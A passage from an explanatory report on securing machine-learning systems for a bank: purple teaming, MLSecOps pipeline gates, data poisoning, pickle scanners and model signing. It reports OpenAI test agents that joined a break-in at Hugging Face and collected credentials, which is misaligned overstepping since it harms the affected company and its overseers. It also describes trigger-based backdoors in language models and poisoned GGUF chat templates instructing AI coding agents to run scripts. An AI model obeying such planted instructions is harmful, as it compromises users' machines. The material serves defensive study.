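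Most of the accounts come from the company that owns the system, which also decides which results to publish. Google DeepMind's account is less doubtful because it includes an unflattering result, the 94.6% attack success rate against its own new model. OpenAI's account of Atlas is harder to assess because it contains no rates.

The Gemini results also give a rough idea of how much tests on known attacks can overstate a fix's benefit. The success rate fell by 74 percentage points on old attacks and by 47 on new ones, although the two tests used different scenarios. This difference can't be used to adjust Phi-3's 75%, because the models and attacks were too different. But a bank that reads such a figure in a supplier's brochure should ask whether the attacker was allowed to try again after the fix.

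Only RvB compares its cycle with another way of working, and it uses software agents rather than people. To find out whether joint work helps people, researchers could give the same findings to two similar groups of defenders. One group would receive a written report, and the other would work through the attacks with the red team. A separate team would then attack both systems without knowing which group had fixed which. Such an experiment would be expensive, but without something like it, claims that purple teaming produces better fixes rest mostly on experience and common sense.

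### Can AI agents write the detection rules?

A purple team also has to write detection rules. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can do this. The Microsoft researchers carried out attacks based on 37 public reports against Linux machines, groups of servers running packaged applications, and Microsoft's Azure cloud, and recorded the logs. An agent could read the reports and search the logs, and then had to submit a detection rule and a working query.

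The score runs from 0 to 1. The finished rule counts for 65% of it, and earlier steps, such as finding the right report, count for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 16 model configurations, at 0.637. It earned about 57% of the points available for the rule itself and the rest of its score from the earlier steps, so 0.637 is not the share of attacks it detected.

The average score across all models was 0.585 on Linux tasks and 0.282 on cloud tasks. The test can't separate the effect of the cloud from that of difficulty, because all eight cloud tasks were in the hardest category while many Linux tasks were easy. The cloud could still matter, since attacks there often leave traces in several logs that an agent has to connect. Newer models would probably score higher, but the gap between simple and complicated attacks may last longer than these scores.

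Purple teaming assumes that defenders write better rules when they know how the attack worked. When Chakraborty and colleagues took the attack reports away from the five best models, the models' total scores fell by between 0.08 and 0.15. They conclude that the reports are essential for good rules. That seems too strong, because most of the fall came from losing the marks for finding a report. The quality of the rules fell by only 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

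A red team can give defenders much more detail than a public report contains, including the exact commands it used and the minute it ran them, so the small effect in this test doesn't rule out a larger one in a joint exercise. GPT-5-Mini's total score also rose, from 0.37 to 0.43, when the researchers gave it general notes by human experts on how to search logs and build rules. A purple team could write similar notes after each exercise, for its agents and for new colleagues.

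The test leaves out much of what makes detection hard at a real company. Each set of logs covers only one to three days, so it can't show how many false alarms a rule would cause over months of ordinary use. The attacks also targeted conventional computer systems, so a good score doesn't show that an agent could write a rule to detect a prompt injection.

### What security staff trust language models to do

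Security staff seem more cautious than the developers of automated defences. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All worked in security operations centres and had used language models. They included analysts, engineers, managers and three red teamers.

Most valued the models for repetitive text work, such as drafting incident reports and summarising threat news, but a majority did not want them making central decisions about what counts as an attack. Some had tried using them to write detection rules, with mixed results. One engineer said the model lacked information about the specific products and mixed things up. One manager's model kept flagging nightly backups as suspected data theft because it lacked the context that large encrypted transfers at night were normal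 there.

About half of the participants blamed such errors on missing information about the organisation at least as much as on the models. If they are right, joint exercises could supply some of that information, such as which alerts the red team caused and which came from ordinary work. But Thurner and colleagues warn that the participants, who were experts in security and not in language models, may have misjudged the causes.

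Not everyone wanted a person to approve every step. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to some alerts, such as those raised when an account logs in from two distant places in less time than it takes to travel between them. An analyst argued that a delay can be worse than a mistake, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly blocked account the next day. Both examples involve actions that are easy to reverse, and ease of reversal is probably a better test of what to automate than whether a language model is involved.

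Participants worried most that analysts would over-rely on the model, stop checking its answers and miss a real attack. A few admitted that they didn't always check. Many therefore preferred models that raise too many alarms to ones that raise too few. But more false alarms could give busy staff even more reason to accept the model's answers without checking them.

The interviewees were a small group, mostly from Western Europe, who volunteered to talk about language models. Models also improved a lot during the 16 months of interviews, so some complaints may be out of date. The concern about habits is less likely to become outdated, since people have more reason to skip a check when the model is usually right. A purple team could measure this by giving analysts an AI-written summary that leaves out the red team's attack and counting how many open the logs.

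## What an MLSecOps pipeline adds to DevSecOps

A purple team's fix has to keep working after the exercise ends. The bank trains a new fraud classifier every week on data that criminals can influence, so the fix has to keep working with each new model. MLSecOps is meant to ensure this by building checks into the pipeline. DevSecOps already does so for ordinary software, which raises the question of how much of MLSecOps is new.

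### Where the word comes from

In the slides for the talk *Introducing MLSecOps*, Eugene Neelou claims to have coined the term "MLSecOps" in 2017. The slides cite no text from that year, so the claim is hard to check. Neelou, who co-founded the AI security company Adversa AI, describes MLSecOps as DevSecOps for "Software 2.0", meaning programs whose behaviour comes from training instead of fixed logic.

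Some academics write SecMLOps instead of MLSecOps. In *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps*, Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta (2024) found that people use the two terms interchangeably and that neither has a widely accepted definition. They searched Google and Google Scholar for practical advice on securing a machine-learning pipeline. They kept 13 of 60 promising results, and following up references produced no more. Only one of the 13 was an academic paper, and three defined the term.

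Calefato and colleagues combined those three into a definition that covers data privacy, model security, and the resilience of both the models and the software around them. That definition would fit almost any security work on a system that contains a model. MLSecOps is more usefully defined by where its controls apply, which is at every stage of MLOps, to the data and the models as well as the code.

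### How much of it is ordinary security

A sceptic might say that MLSecOps is DevSecOps with a new name, useful mainly to people who sell tools. Calefato and colleagues collected 15 risks and 27 recommended practices from their sources, and the risks allow a rough test of this view. They can be sorted by whether a company that used no machine learning would recognise them:

- **Ordinary (8):** unauthorised access, theft of data, data breaches, malicious insiders, code injection, vulnerable tools and libraries, violations of regulations, and staff who know too little about security.
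- **Specific to machine learning (3):** data poisoning, adversarial attacks, and the tampering, theft or inversion of models. Inversion means working out training data from a model's answers.
- **In between (4):** vulnerabilities in deployed models, untested models from other companies, poor visibility of what a model is doing, and unnoticed drops in its performance.

The sceptic is mostly right on this point. Calefato and colleagues also conclude that most of the risks and practices are well known in computer security, although they often apply to new targets such as training datasets. Neelou goes too far in the other direction by claiming, on a closing slide, that traditional cybersecurity solutions "don't help", since any competent security team can fix the problem if the bank leaves its training data in an unprotected folder.

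Counting how many sources mention each risk gives a different result. Seven of the 13 sources mention adversarial attacks, seven mention attacks on the model itself, and six mention data poisoning. Among the ordinary risks, only vulnerable tools and libraries are mentioned as often as data poisoning. These counts reflect what people chose to write about, mostly in blog posts and trade articles, so they are weak evidence of how often the attacks happen.

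Some of the recommended practices are borrowed from DevSecOps and don't stop every attack on a machine-learning system. Calefato and colleagues suggest encrypting training data and masking sensitive fields to protect against manipulation of data and models. Encryption would make it harder for an intruder to read or alter the bank's records, but it would not stop the gang in the earlier example, whose payments are real and reach the records through the bank's own payment system.

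DevSecOps checks mostly run when somebody changes the code, a setting or a dependency. The gang changes none of these, so the bank also needs checks that run when the data change.

### The nine stages

OpenSSF's August 2025 guide divides the life of a machine-learning system into nine stages. It assigns threats, security measures and tools to each stage, taking the threats from a 2023 list by OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws. The third column of the table below combines gaps that OpenSSF describes with threats that it places at each stage.

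| Stage | What DevSecOps already checks | What it misses | What MLSecOps adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning and design | Likely attacks on the design; minimum security rules | Untrustworthy datasets and pre-trained models; ways to copy the model | Threat models that include data and models; rules for accepting them from outside |
| 2. Data engineering | Encryption, access rights, logs, backups | False records in a valid format; a changed mix of sources | Trust levels for sources; versions of each dataset; checks for anomalies |
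| 3. Experimentation | Known flaws in tools and libraries | Backdoors in a downloaded model | Records of every experiment; tests with drifted, corrupted and hostile inputs |
| 4. Pipeline development and testing | Code review; code scans; tests with malformed inputs | Tampered test data; evaluation code that tests too little | Attempts to make the pipeline produce a bad model; comparison with a reference model |
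| 5. Continuous integration | Isolated builds; flaws in dependencies | Hidden layers in a model that respond to a trigger | Scans of model files |
| 6. Continuous deployment | Authentic packages; secure settings | Altered parameters in a model that still seems to work | Checks on the model's origin; a block on old, vulnerable versions |
| 7. Continuous training | Security updates for the pipeline's software | Poisoned feedback; slow changes over many cycles | Checks on new data and its suppliers; tests of each new model's security |
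| 8. Model serving | Access control; secure servers; limits on requests | Adversarial examples; queries that copy the model or reveal training data | Checks on inputs and outputs; monitoring of how people query the model |
| 9. Monitoring | Errors, traffic and outages | Wrong answers that cause no error | Alerts on changes in inputs, outputs and accuracy |

The second stage is open to an attack that ordinary data checks and code scans would probably miss. For example, a pipeline might draw half its training data from each of two sources, one less reliable than the other. An attacker, probably an insider, edits a configuration file so that the less reliable source supplies 70%. Each record is unchanged and passes its checks, but the model learns from a worse mixture. A colleague who reviewed the edit might stop it, but only if they knew why the ratio mattered.

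Code scanners have a similar limitation at the fourth stage. They may flag a dangerous function or an insecure file permission, but OpenSSF points out that they will not detect an inadequate evaluation script.

OpenSSF's guide describes MLSecOps as a layer on top of ordinary security, which should already be mature. OpenSSF recommends dozens of existing tools but acknowledges that several need extending before they can describe models and training data properly. The guide includes no data on how well its measures work. It also concentrates on classic machine learning, so it is more useful for the bank's fraud classifier than for its email assistant.

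### Why retraining is the hard part

Continuous training is the part of an MLSecOps pipeline with the least equivalent in DevSecOps. A flaw fixed in ordinary code normally stays fixed until somebody edits something, and the edit triggers the tests. But a retrained model can behave differently even if nobody has changed the code.

One cause is poisoned data. OpenSSF warns that manipulated records can enter the training data each time a model is retrained, and that updates come too fast for people to review each one. A bank that retrains a classifier weekly, for example, would have 52 versions to review each year.

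Retraining can also undo a fix without any attacker. Suppose the bank repairs its classifier by adding 500 correctly labelled examples of the gang's pattern, and the pipeline always trains on the latest 12 months of payments. After a year, the examples drop out. If the fix worked and the gang gave up, no new examples will have replaced them, so the classifier may stop detecting the pattern.

Legitimate changes in the data can have the same effect. Weeks of Christmas shopping data might train the classifier to accept large payments to unfamiliar shops, which some thieves also make.

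The bank can't stop retraining, since fraudsters change their methods. Three of the sources Calefato and colleagues reviewed also recommend retraining as a security practice, because it lets a company replace a failing model quickly. Retraining every three months would leave more time for review, but the classifier would be slower to learn about new kinds of fraud.

The assistant has a similar problem. If the supplier updates the underlying model, the assistant may start following instructions it used to ignore, even though the bank hasn't changed its own code.

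### One retraining run at the bank

Suppose the bank's purple team has staged the gang's attack on a copy of the classifier and fixed the weakness. The next retraining run begins on Sunday night. A gate is a check that the run must pass before it continues. The figures in this example are invented.

The pipeline collects a million payments from the past week, and the first gate checks their format and number and looks for missing values. The gang's 300 payments pass because they are genuine and, at 0.03% of the total, barely move any average. The gate therefore has to examine groups of accounts too. For example, it can count how many payments labelled legitimate come from accounts less than three months old that mostly pay one another. The bank could treat those payments as unlabelled and leave them out of training until the accounts have a longer history, but the classifier would then learn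 more slowly about new customers.

If the gate raises an alarm only when a figure rises by more than 2% from the week before, an attacker who stays just under that limit can raise the figure by almost half in 20 weeks, since 1.02²⁰ is about 1.49. Comparing each week with a fixed reference would catch this, but real changes in spending would also set off alarms that somebody would have to investigate.

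*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reference of this kind, a "golden dataset" of verified examples at least 10% the size of the training data. The pipeline quarantines new data for review when they differ from this dataset by more than a set amount. The idea is sound, but 10% of the bank's yearly payments would be about five million, far more than its investigators could verify. A few thousand carefully checked payments would be more realistic, though they would miss some rare patterns.

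The pipeline then trains the model in an isolated environment that records the code version, data and settings. OpenSSF notes that repeating a training run seldom produces an identical model, so to spot a suspicious change, a bank must first know how much variation is normal. It can train two classifiers on the same data and count how often they disagree. If they disagree on 0.2% of payments, and the new classifier disagrees with last week's on 1.5%, the new data have probably changed its behaviour and someone should check the affected payments.

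The third gate tests the finished classifier. The gang's false labels also reach the payments held out for testing, so the bank tests on payments that its investigators have checked. The bank also needs regression tests for each weakness fixed in an earlier exercise, and robustness tests in which a program varies the amount, hour and payee of known frauds.

| Test | Classifier in service | New classifier |
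|---|---|---|
| Verified frauds caught | 905 of 1,000 | 912 of 1,000 |
| Variants of the gang's pattern caught | 37 of 40 | 12 of 40 |

The bank blocks the release because the second row shows that the new classifier has largely lost the fix. A gate that checked only the first row would release the classifier, because it catches more fraud overall. The 40 variants must stay out of the training data, for the same reason the email filter needed a test on fresh emails.

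After the engineers correct the data and retrain, the classifier passes and receives 5% of live payments. This staged release can reveal within hours that the classifier holds too many legitimate payments. It is much worse at revealing missed fraud, because customers may take weeks to report it. The bank can get an earlier warning by scoring the same payments with the old and new classifiers and having investigators examine a sample of those that only the old one would hold.

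Once the classifier handles all payments, monitoring tracks the payments, their scores and the share of payments held, and raises drift alarms when these change. Attackers can target the alarms too. In an example from OpenSSF, an attacker keeps sending harmless but statistically unusual inputs until staff stop taking the alarms seriously. When a drift alarm goes off at the bank, staff should also inspect the data before retraining the classifier, because an attack may have caused the drift.

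If something goes wrong, the bank can roll back to an earlier classifier. Last week's version may not be early enough, because a gang working slowly could have started adding bad records ten weeks ago. The engineers can run the new regression test on each stored version until they find one that passes. They must also pause automatic retraining and remove the bad records, or the next run will learn from them again.

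Rollback can also bring back an old weakness, and OpenSSF recommends version control partly to stop somebody from installing an outdated, vulnerable model. The bank should therefore run its current tests on an old classifier before putting it back in service. Zhang and colleagues suggest preparing a "safe mode" model that puts security ahead of performance. For the bank, that might be a classifier that holds more payments than usual during the investigation.

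### The limits of screening data

The data gate works best when harmful records look different from harmless ones, but Anthropic has described a case in which they don't. Researchers had a model that preferred owls generate number sequences, then trained a second model on those sequences, and the second model came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies can spread the same way through data that looks benign, so a reviewer who read every example would find nothing wrong.

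The effect occurs only when both models come from the same base model, and it can't occur in a fraud classifier that learns from customers' payments. It could matter for the assistant if the bank fine-tuned the assistant on text written by another version of the same model.

Another way to screen data is to train a trial model on a suspicious batch and see whether the model misbehaves. This can fail too. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned data had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor when combined with clean data.

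In one experiment, researchers tried to make a small language model answer in German whenever a prompt contained a particular name. After training on 5,000 poisoned examples, none of which contained German, the model never did so. When they mixed the same examples with 100,000 clean ones, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the name appeared, and never otherwise. Longer training on the poisoned examples alone did not produce the effect, so the clean data must have contributed something besides additional training.

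Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples helped the model learn the trigger by providing contrast. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so poisoned examples alone don't show which one goes with the unwanted behaviour, and training tends to link the behaviour to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation, and the model learns to respond to it.

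The effect also appeared in an image classifier, which is closer to the bank's fraud system. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, some of which had a white patch and a false label of seven. The network then mistook other patched digits for sevens about 10% of the time. When they added correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data, that rate rose to about 60%, but the network almost never mistook unpatched digits for sevens.

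The researchers used small models and data designed to study the effect. It was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. A payment pipeline may supply such clean examples, because honest customers make a million similar payments every week. Nobody has shown that the effect occurs in fraud classifiers, but the bank has no good reason to assume that they are immune.

A batch that seemed harmless in March could therefore cause harm in April, when it is mixed with other data. The bank should test the finished classifier, trained on the full mixture, and repeat the test after every retraining. These tests can still miss a backdoor, because the testers don't know its trigger.

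### The pedestrian-detection experiment

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure what SecMLOps achieves by applying it to software that finds pedestrians in street images, a task self-driving cars must perform. Their plan assigns security duties to eight roles, from business stakeholder to SecMLOps engineer, and lists ten controls, including encryption, access rights and audit logs. The experiment tested defences against poisoning and adversarial examples.

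The images came from CityPersons, a public dataset of street scenes from 27 cities, with 2,975 images for training and 500 for testing. The main score is the miss rate, the share of pedestrians that the detector fails to find. Because a detector can miss fewer people by raising more false alarms, the researchers averaged the miss rate over nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image.

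They used three attacks:

- **Data poisoning** moved the labels of some pedestrians onto objects such as trees and streetlights. Each label had a 10% chance of being wrong in the main test.
- **The fast gradient sign method (FGSM)** changes an image x in a single step to x + ε · sign(∇L). Here ∇L is the gradient of the detector's error, which shows how to change each pixel to increase that error, and ε sets the size of the change. The main test used 0.03.
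- **DeepFool** makes a series of small changes until the detector's answer flips, then goes slightly further. The extra distance, called the overshoot, was also 0.03.

The defence combined four known techniques. CutMix pastes pieces of training images into one another, which dilutes poisoned examples. Early stopping ends training when the detector stops improving on images held out of training. Adversarial training adds altered images to the training data. Model distillation transfers what one model has learned to another, which the researchers expected to improve robustness.

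The table gives miss rates in per cent, first for pedestrians who are reasonably large and visible, then for a wider set that includes small and partly hidden ones.

| Attack | Visible, undefended | Visible, defended | Wider set, undefended | Wider set, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 11.4 | 35.8 | 38.3 |
| Poisoning | 21.7 | 12.8 | 44.1 | 41.6 |
| FGSM | 35.6 | 14.9 | 56.0 | 42.3 |
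| DeepFool | 38.4 | 18.1 | 54.1 | 45.4 |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2 | 17.6 | 57.6 | 44.3 |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5 | 18.6 | 61.2 | 46.8 |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4 | 22.8 | 72.5 | 49.9 |

The defences helped against every attack, and helped most against the combined ones. They helped much less against poisoning on the wider set, where the miss rate fell by 2.5 percentage points. Small differences in the table may be noise, such as the defended detector doing slightly better against poisoning and FGSM together than against DeepFool alone.

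The defence raised the miss rate from 9.9% to 11.4% when nobody attacked, which is presumably most of the time. That means about 15% more missed pedestrians. In a separate comparison of training settings, the miss rate rose from 11.3% without defences to 16.35% with moderate adversarial training, and to 23.65% when the researchers doubled the size of the alterations used in training. That last detector also needed 450 passes through the training data to settle, compared with 290 for the undefended one.

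The defences also slowed the detector from 39 to 47 milliseconds per image. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 11 centimetres in the extra time, so the added misses seem more worrying than the delay. The researchers report that compressing the model reduced the slowdown to 8% and kept 94% of its robustness.

It is less clear that the results support SecMLOps as a way of working. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the framework's emphasis on continuous monitoring as well as its defences, but the experiment compared detectors trained with and without four techniques, which engineers could use without adopting SecMLOps. Early stopping with adversarial training sometimes matched or outperformed all four together. With 15% of the labels at risk of poisoning, though, the full combination had a miss rate of about 22%, compared with about 30% for that pair.

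The experiment also leaves out repeated retraining. To test the pipeline itself, researchers could retrain a model every week for several months while an attacker slips in false labels. They could compare a team that uses MLSecOps gates with one that uses only DevSecOps checks, and record how many fixes each loses and how long each takes to notice.

### A gate at 80% of baseline

The most specific rule in the SecMLOps plan is a release gate that requires a model to keep at least 80% of its baseline performance under FGSM and DeepFool attacks, at strengths of up to 0.03, before it goes into production. A numerical limit is easy to automate, and it prevents a team under pressure from accepting a poor result. But this limit depends heavily on details the rule doesn't specify.

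The rule doesn't specify how to measure performance. If performance means the share of pedestrians found, the undefended detector's baseline is about 90%, and the threshold is 80% of that, or 72%. The defended detector passes easily, and the undefended one fails. But a detector that missed 28 of every 100 clearly visible pedestrians during an attack, almost three times the normal miss rate, would also pass. If the rule instead means that the miss rate may rise by no more than a fifth, the limit is about 12%, and even the defended detector fails under both attacks.

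The baseline is ambiguous too. If engineers compare each new model's score under attack with its own score without an attack, a worse model gets an easier test. A detector that finds 70% of pedestrians without an attack would need to find only 80% of that, or 56%, under attack. The gate should use a fixed reference and set a separate minimum for performance without an attack.

Fixed attacks also make the gate easier to pass. The experiment's adversarial training used a multi-step variant of FGSM, so the detector had already been trained on attacks similar to those in the test. As with the prompt injection defences, passing is therefore only weak evidence that a model is robust, though failing is good evidence that it isn't.

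An average can also hide the loss of a particular fix. The bank's current classifier catches 905 of 1,000 verified frauds, so a gate that requires 80% of that figure would accept a new classifier that caught 724. The new classifier could pass even if it missed every variant of the gang's pattern.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their settings suit pedestrian detection and could be counterproductive elsewhere. A limit on pixel changes, for example, does not apply to payments. The bank would need to define attacks by what a thief can easily change, such as the hour, the payee, or how many smaller payments a large one is split into. It could then set separate minimums for catching ordinary fraud, fraud altered in these ways, and each attack it has already fixed, along with a maximum for legitimate payments held.

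Strict gates will sometimes block a good classifier. The bank can usually tolerate that, because last week's classifier just stays in service for another week. If the gates block several releases in a row, the delay becomes a risk, and the engineers need to find out whether the problem is in the data, the classifier or the tests.

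## Checking where a model came from: file scanning, signatures and provenance

The gates at the end of the bank's pipeline test one particular file. They don't help if somebody replaces that file before the server loads it, or if the bank downloads a model containing code that attacks its computers before testing begins. Other controls address these problems by scanning the file for harmful code or by establishing who made it and how.

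### Why loading a model can run code

Most machine-learning software uses the programming language Python, which has a built-in file format called pickle. Pickle can store almost any Python object by saving a list of instructions for rebuilding it, which Python carries out when it loads the file. One instruction fetches a function by name, and another runs it. A legitimate model file uses them to call, for example, a function that arranges the model's parameters into tables. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating system commands, and the bank's server would run the attacker's command while loading the file, before the model scored any payments.

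Security researchers have warned about pickle's risks since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), but the format is still common. In March 2025, Kellas, Li and colleagues examined every collection of model files on Hugging Face with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model only in that format.

### Scanners and restricted loaders

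A scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and checks the functions they name against a list of forbidden ones. A restricted loader instead has a list of permitted functions and rejects any file that names others. PyTorch, a popular library for training models, has used a restricted loader by default since November 2024.

Kellas and colleagues compared four tools: two scanners, PyTorch's loader, and their own loader, PickleBall. PickleBall reads the source code of the library that produced a model and works out which functions a harmless model from that library would need. They tested the tools on 84 malicious models, some real and some made for research, and 252 harmless ones.

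| Tool | Type | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 of 84 (11%) | 16 of 252 (6%) |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that watches the model load | 40 of 84 (48%) | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's loader | Restricted loader | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 (38%) |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20%) |

Five of the nine models that ModelScan missed used functions that weren't on its list of functions to flag. Three others fetched their harmful part from elsewhere while loading, so it wasn't in the file for the scanner to find. ModelTracer flagged only four kinds of system call and did not flag models that read or changed files. A longer list would catch more of these models, but Python has a huge number of functions, and many that look harmless can run others.

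The loaders' false alarms are less of a problem than they look in the table. All 95 harmless models that PyTorch's loader blocked came from four of the 16 libraries in the test, and it loaded every model from the other 12. A bank can therefore find out in advance whether the loader works with the libraries it uses. Libraries that don't work with the loader are still a problem. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, switched the loader off so that their models would open, which leaves flair's users dependent on scanners.

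A restricted loader with a perfect score against 84 known files can still be vulnerable to new attacks. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) has since described attacks that got past PyTorch's loader and ten scanners.

Scanners also have flaws. Hugging Face relies heavily on one called picklescan, and *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), by the software security company JFrog, describes three ways to get around it. In two of them, picklescan interpreted a file differently from PyTorch and stopped with an error, while PyTorch loaded the same file normally. JFrog reported the flaws in June 2025, and picklescan's maintainers fixed them nine weeks later. Sonatype had found four earlier flaws, and Rapid7 lists another from 2026. JFrog recommends that companies reject any model whose scan fails for any reason, which would have stopped the two attacks that relied on errors.

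JFrog nevertheless prefers lists of forbidden functions, if researchers keep them up to date. It argues that strict lists of permitted functions slow developers down and tempt them to turn the check off. JFrog sells such a scanner, but flair shows that the worry is reasonable. The choice probably depends on who is checking. A public hub has to accept models from every library, so a restrictive list would block many legitimate models. The bank can be strict because it uses only a handful of libraries.

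### Formats that hold only weights

A simpler solution is to stop using pickle. Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022. A safetensors file holds only the values of a model's parameters, or weights, so an attacker can't choose functions to run when the file is loaded. Independent auditors have reviewed the format.

Safetensors makes the weights file safe to open, but a model usually comes with other files. Developers who convert a model often leave the old pickle version beside the new one, and people who fine-tune a safetensors model sometimes add a pickle file of training settings. The bank should therefore download only the files it needs.

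Attackers can also put their code in a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model that appeared on Hugging Face in May. Its description was almost identical to OpenAI's, except that it told users to run a script. The script printed fake training results while, on Windows machines, it downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The fake became the top trending model on the site, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers inflated that figure, since nearly all of the 667 accounts that liked the model had names that looked computer-generated. Nobody knows how many people ran the script. A pickle scanner would have missed the malicious code because it wasn't in a pickle file.

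Some models need custom Python code to load, which runs only if the user permits it. In November 2026, JFrog found fake models that used such code to steal credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that one of them contained no weights and that Hugging Face gave no warning about it. JFrog found no real victims.

A model file without any such code can still carry a prompt injection. GGUF, a format that people often use to run language models on their own computers, includes a chat template, which the software applies to every prompt. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the security firm malspark found five GGUF models with malicious templates. Three contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script. The other two made the model begin each reply with a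 command that would unpack a program hidden at the end of the file. The five models had 2,428 downloads, but the number of infections was probably much lower, because a person or agent had to run the command, and the attacker added the two reply templates only a day before malspark counted the downloads.

Datasets need the same suspicion. OpenAI's test agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 that started with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing software to run code on one of its machines. From there, the agents collected credentials and moved into other systems. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered any public models.

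### Signing a model, step by step

Scanning a file doesn't establish who made it. Digital signatures do, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to apply them to models. At the bank, signing the fraud classifier would work like this:

1. Once the classifier has passed its tests, a signing program computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each of its files, including the weights and the configuration.
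2. The program writes a manifest, a list of the files and their hashes. Signing the whole list protects against someone who leaves the weights alone and swaps the configuration.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. It records the signature in a log that others can inspect.
5. Before the server loads the classifier, a checking program computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. It then uses the matching public key to confirm that the expected signer signed the manifest.

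The private key is a weak point, because anyone who steals it can sign anything. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids keeping a key for long. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the training pipeline proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A log entry records that the model was signed while the certificate was valid, so others can check the signature years later.

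The log also makes it visible when a dishonest employee releases a model in the company's name, but somebody at the company has to be watching the log to notice. Sigstore's developers say the log prevents such releases, which is strictly an overstatement.

The last step requires the customer to know whose signature to expect. The makers of the fake OpenAI model could have signed it under a name of their own, and the signature would have been valid. A program that accepts any valid signature would then have accepted the model.

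### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models but calls this "an experimental feature". OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs models automatically as people upload them.

Customers mostly have to check signatures themselves. NVIDIA's customers download the signature and the company's certificate and then run a command, and IBM also gives its users a command to run. Neither company says how many people do this, and probably most do not. Sigstore's developers would like model hubs to check signatures on upload and display the result, which would be easier for users but require them to trust the hub.

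The timing of the signature also matters. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature can't reveal changes made between training and signing. Sigstore recommends signing as part of training, which closes this gap. Even then, Google (2025) notes that the guarantee depends on there being no intruders in the training infrastructure.

### Two attacks on LiteLLM

Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026, and the two cases show what signatures can and can't detect. LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects software to AI models from many suppliers. It attracts attackers because it often holds the keys to a company's accounts with those suppliers.

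On 24 March, an attacker put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers install packages. Both versions searched for passwords and keys and sent them to the attacker. They were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the attacker seems to have bypassed the project's release pipeline and uploaded the packages directly. The maintainers suspect that the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the pipeline ran.

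A customer who required proof that a package came from the official pipeline could have rejected both versions. The maintainers later built a new pipeline and began signing their Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software. They advise customers to get the public key from a fixed early version of the project, so that a later intruder can't replace both the software and the key.

*LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October hackers used stolen access tokens both to submit malicious packages and to approve them. According to the maintainers' account, summarised in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026), the attacker pointed LiteLLM's official pipeline at a lookalike copy of the source code, and the pipeline built, signed and published the result. It stayed on PyPI for about two hours.

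The malicious version installed a startup hook, code that Python runs whenever it starts (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*). Any Python program on the machine could therefore set off the theft, even if it never used LiteLLM. Checking the signature would not have helped, because the official pipeline had signed the package.

In March, customers who had taken the much simpler precaution of fixing the version number in their settings did not receive the malicious packages. A bank that waited a week before installing any new version would have avoided both attacks, but it would also have to wait for urgent security fixes unless it made exceptions.

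### Provenance records

Provenance is a verifiable record of the data, code and process that produced a model. For ordinary software, the best-known scheme is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). It provides a standard format for recording how a program was built, and requirements that a project can adopt in stages. Such a record might have exposed October's attack. If the build system had recorded the source code's address in an entry the attacker couldn't edit, a customer who compared it with the real project's address would have noticed the lookalike.

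With a related tool, in-toto, the owner of a pipeline specifies the order of its steps and who may carry out each one. The tool then checks the signed records of those steps against this plan. At the bank, the plan might require the data gate to run before training and a particular team to approve the release.

Records of this kind are harder to check for models than for programs. An engineer who doubts a program's record can sometimes rebuild the program from its source and compare the hashes. That doesn't work for a model, since retraining seldom reproduces it exactly.

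*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes using hardware to authenticate the record of how a model was made. (The framework is unrelated to the MITRE ATLAS catalogue or OpenAI's browser.) Each step that changes the model, from data preparation to deployment, has to produce a signed record. The steps run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps other software out and can issue a signed statement of which program it is running. A separate service stores the records, and a customer or regulator can compare them with what should have happened to see if a contractor skipped a step or used a different dataset.

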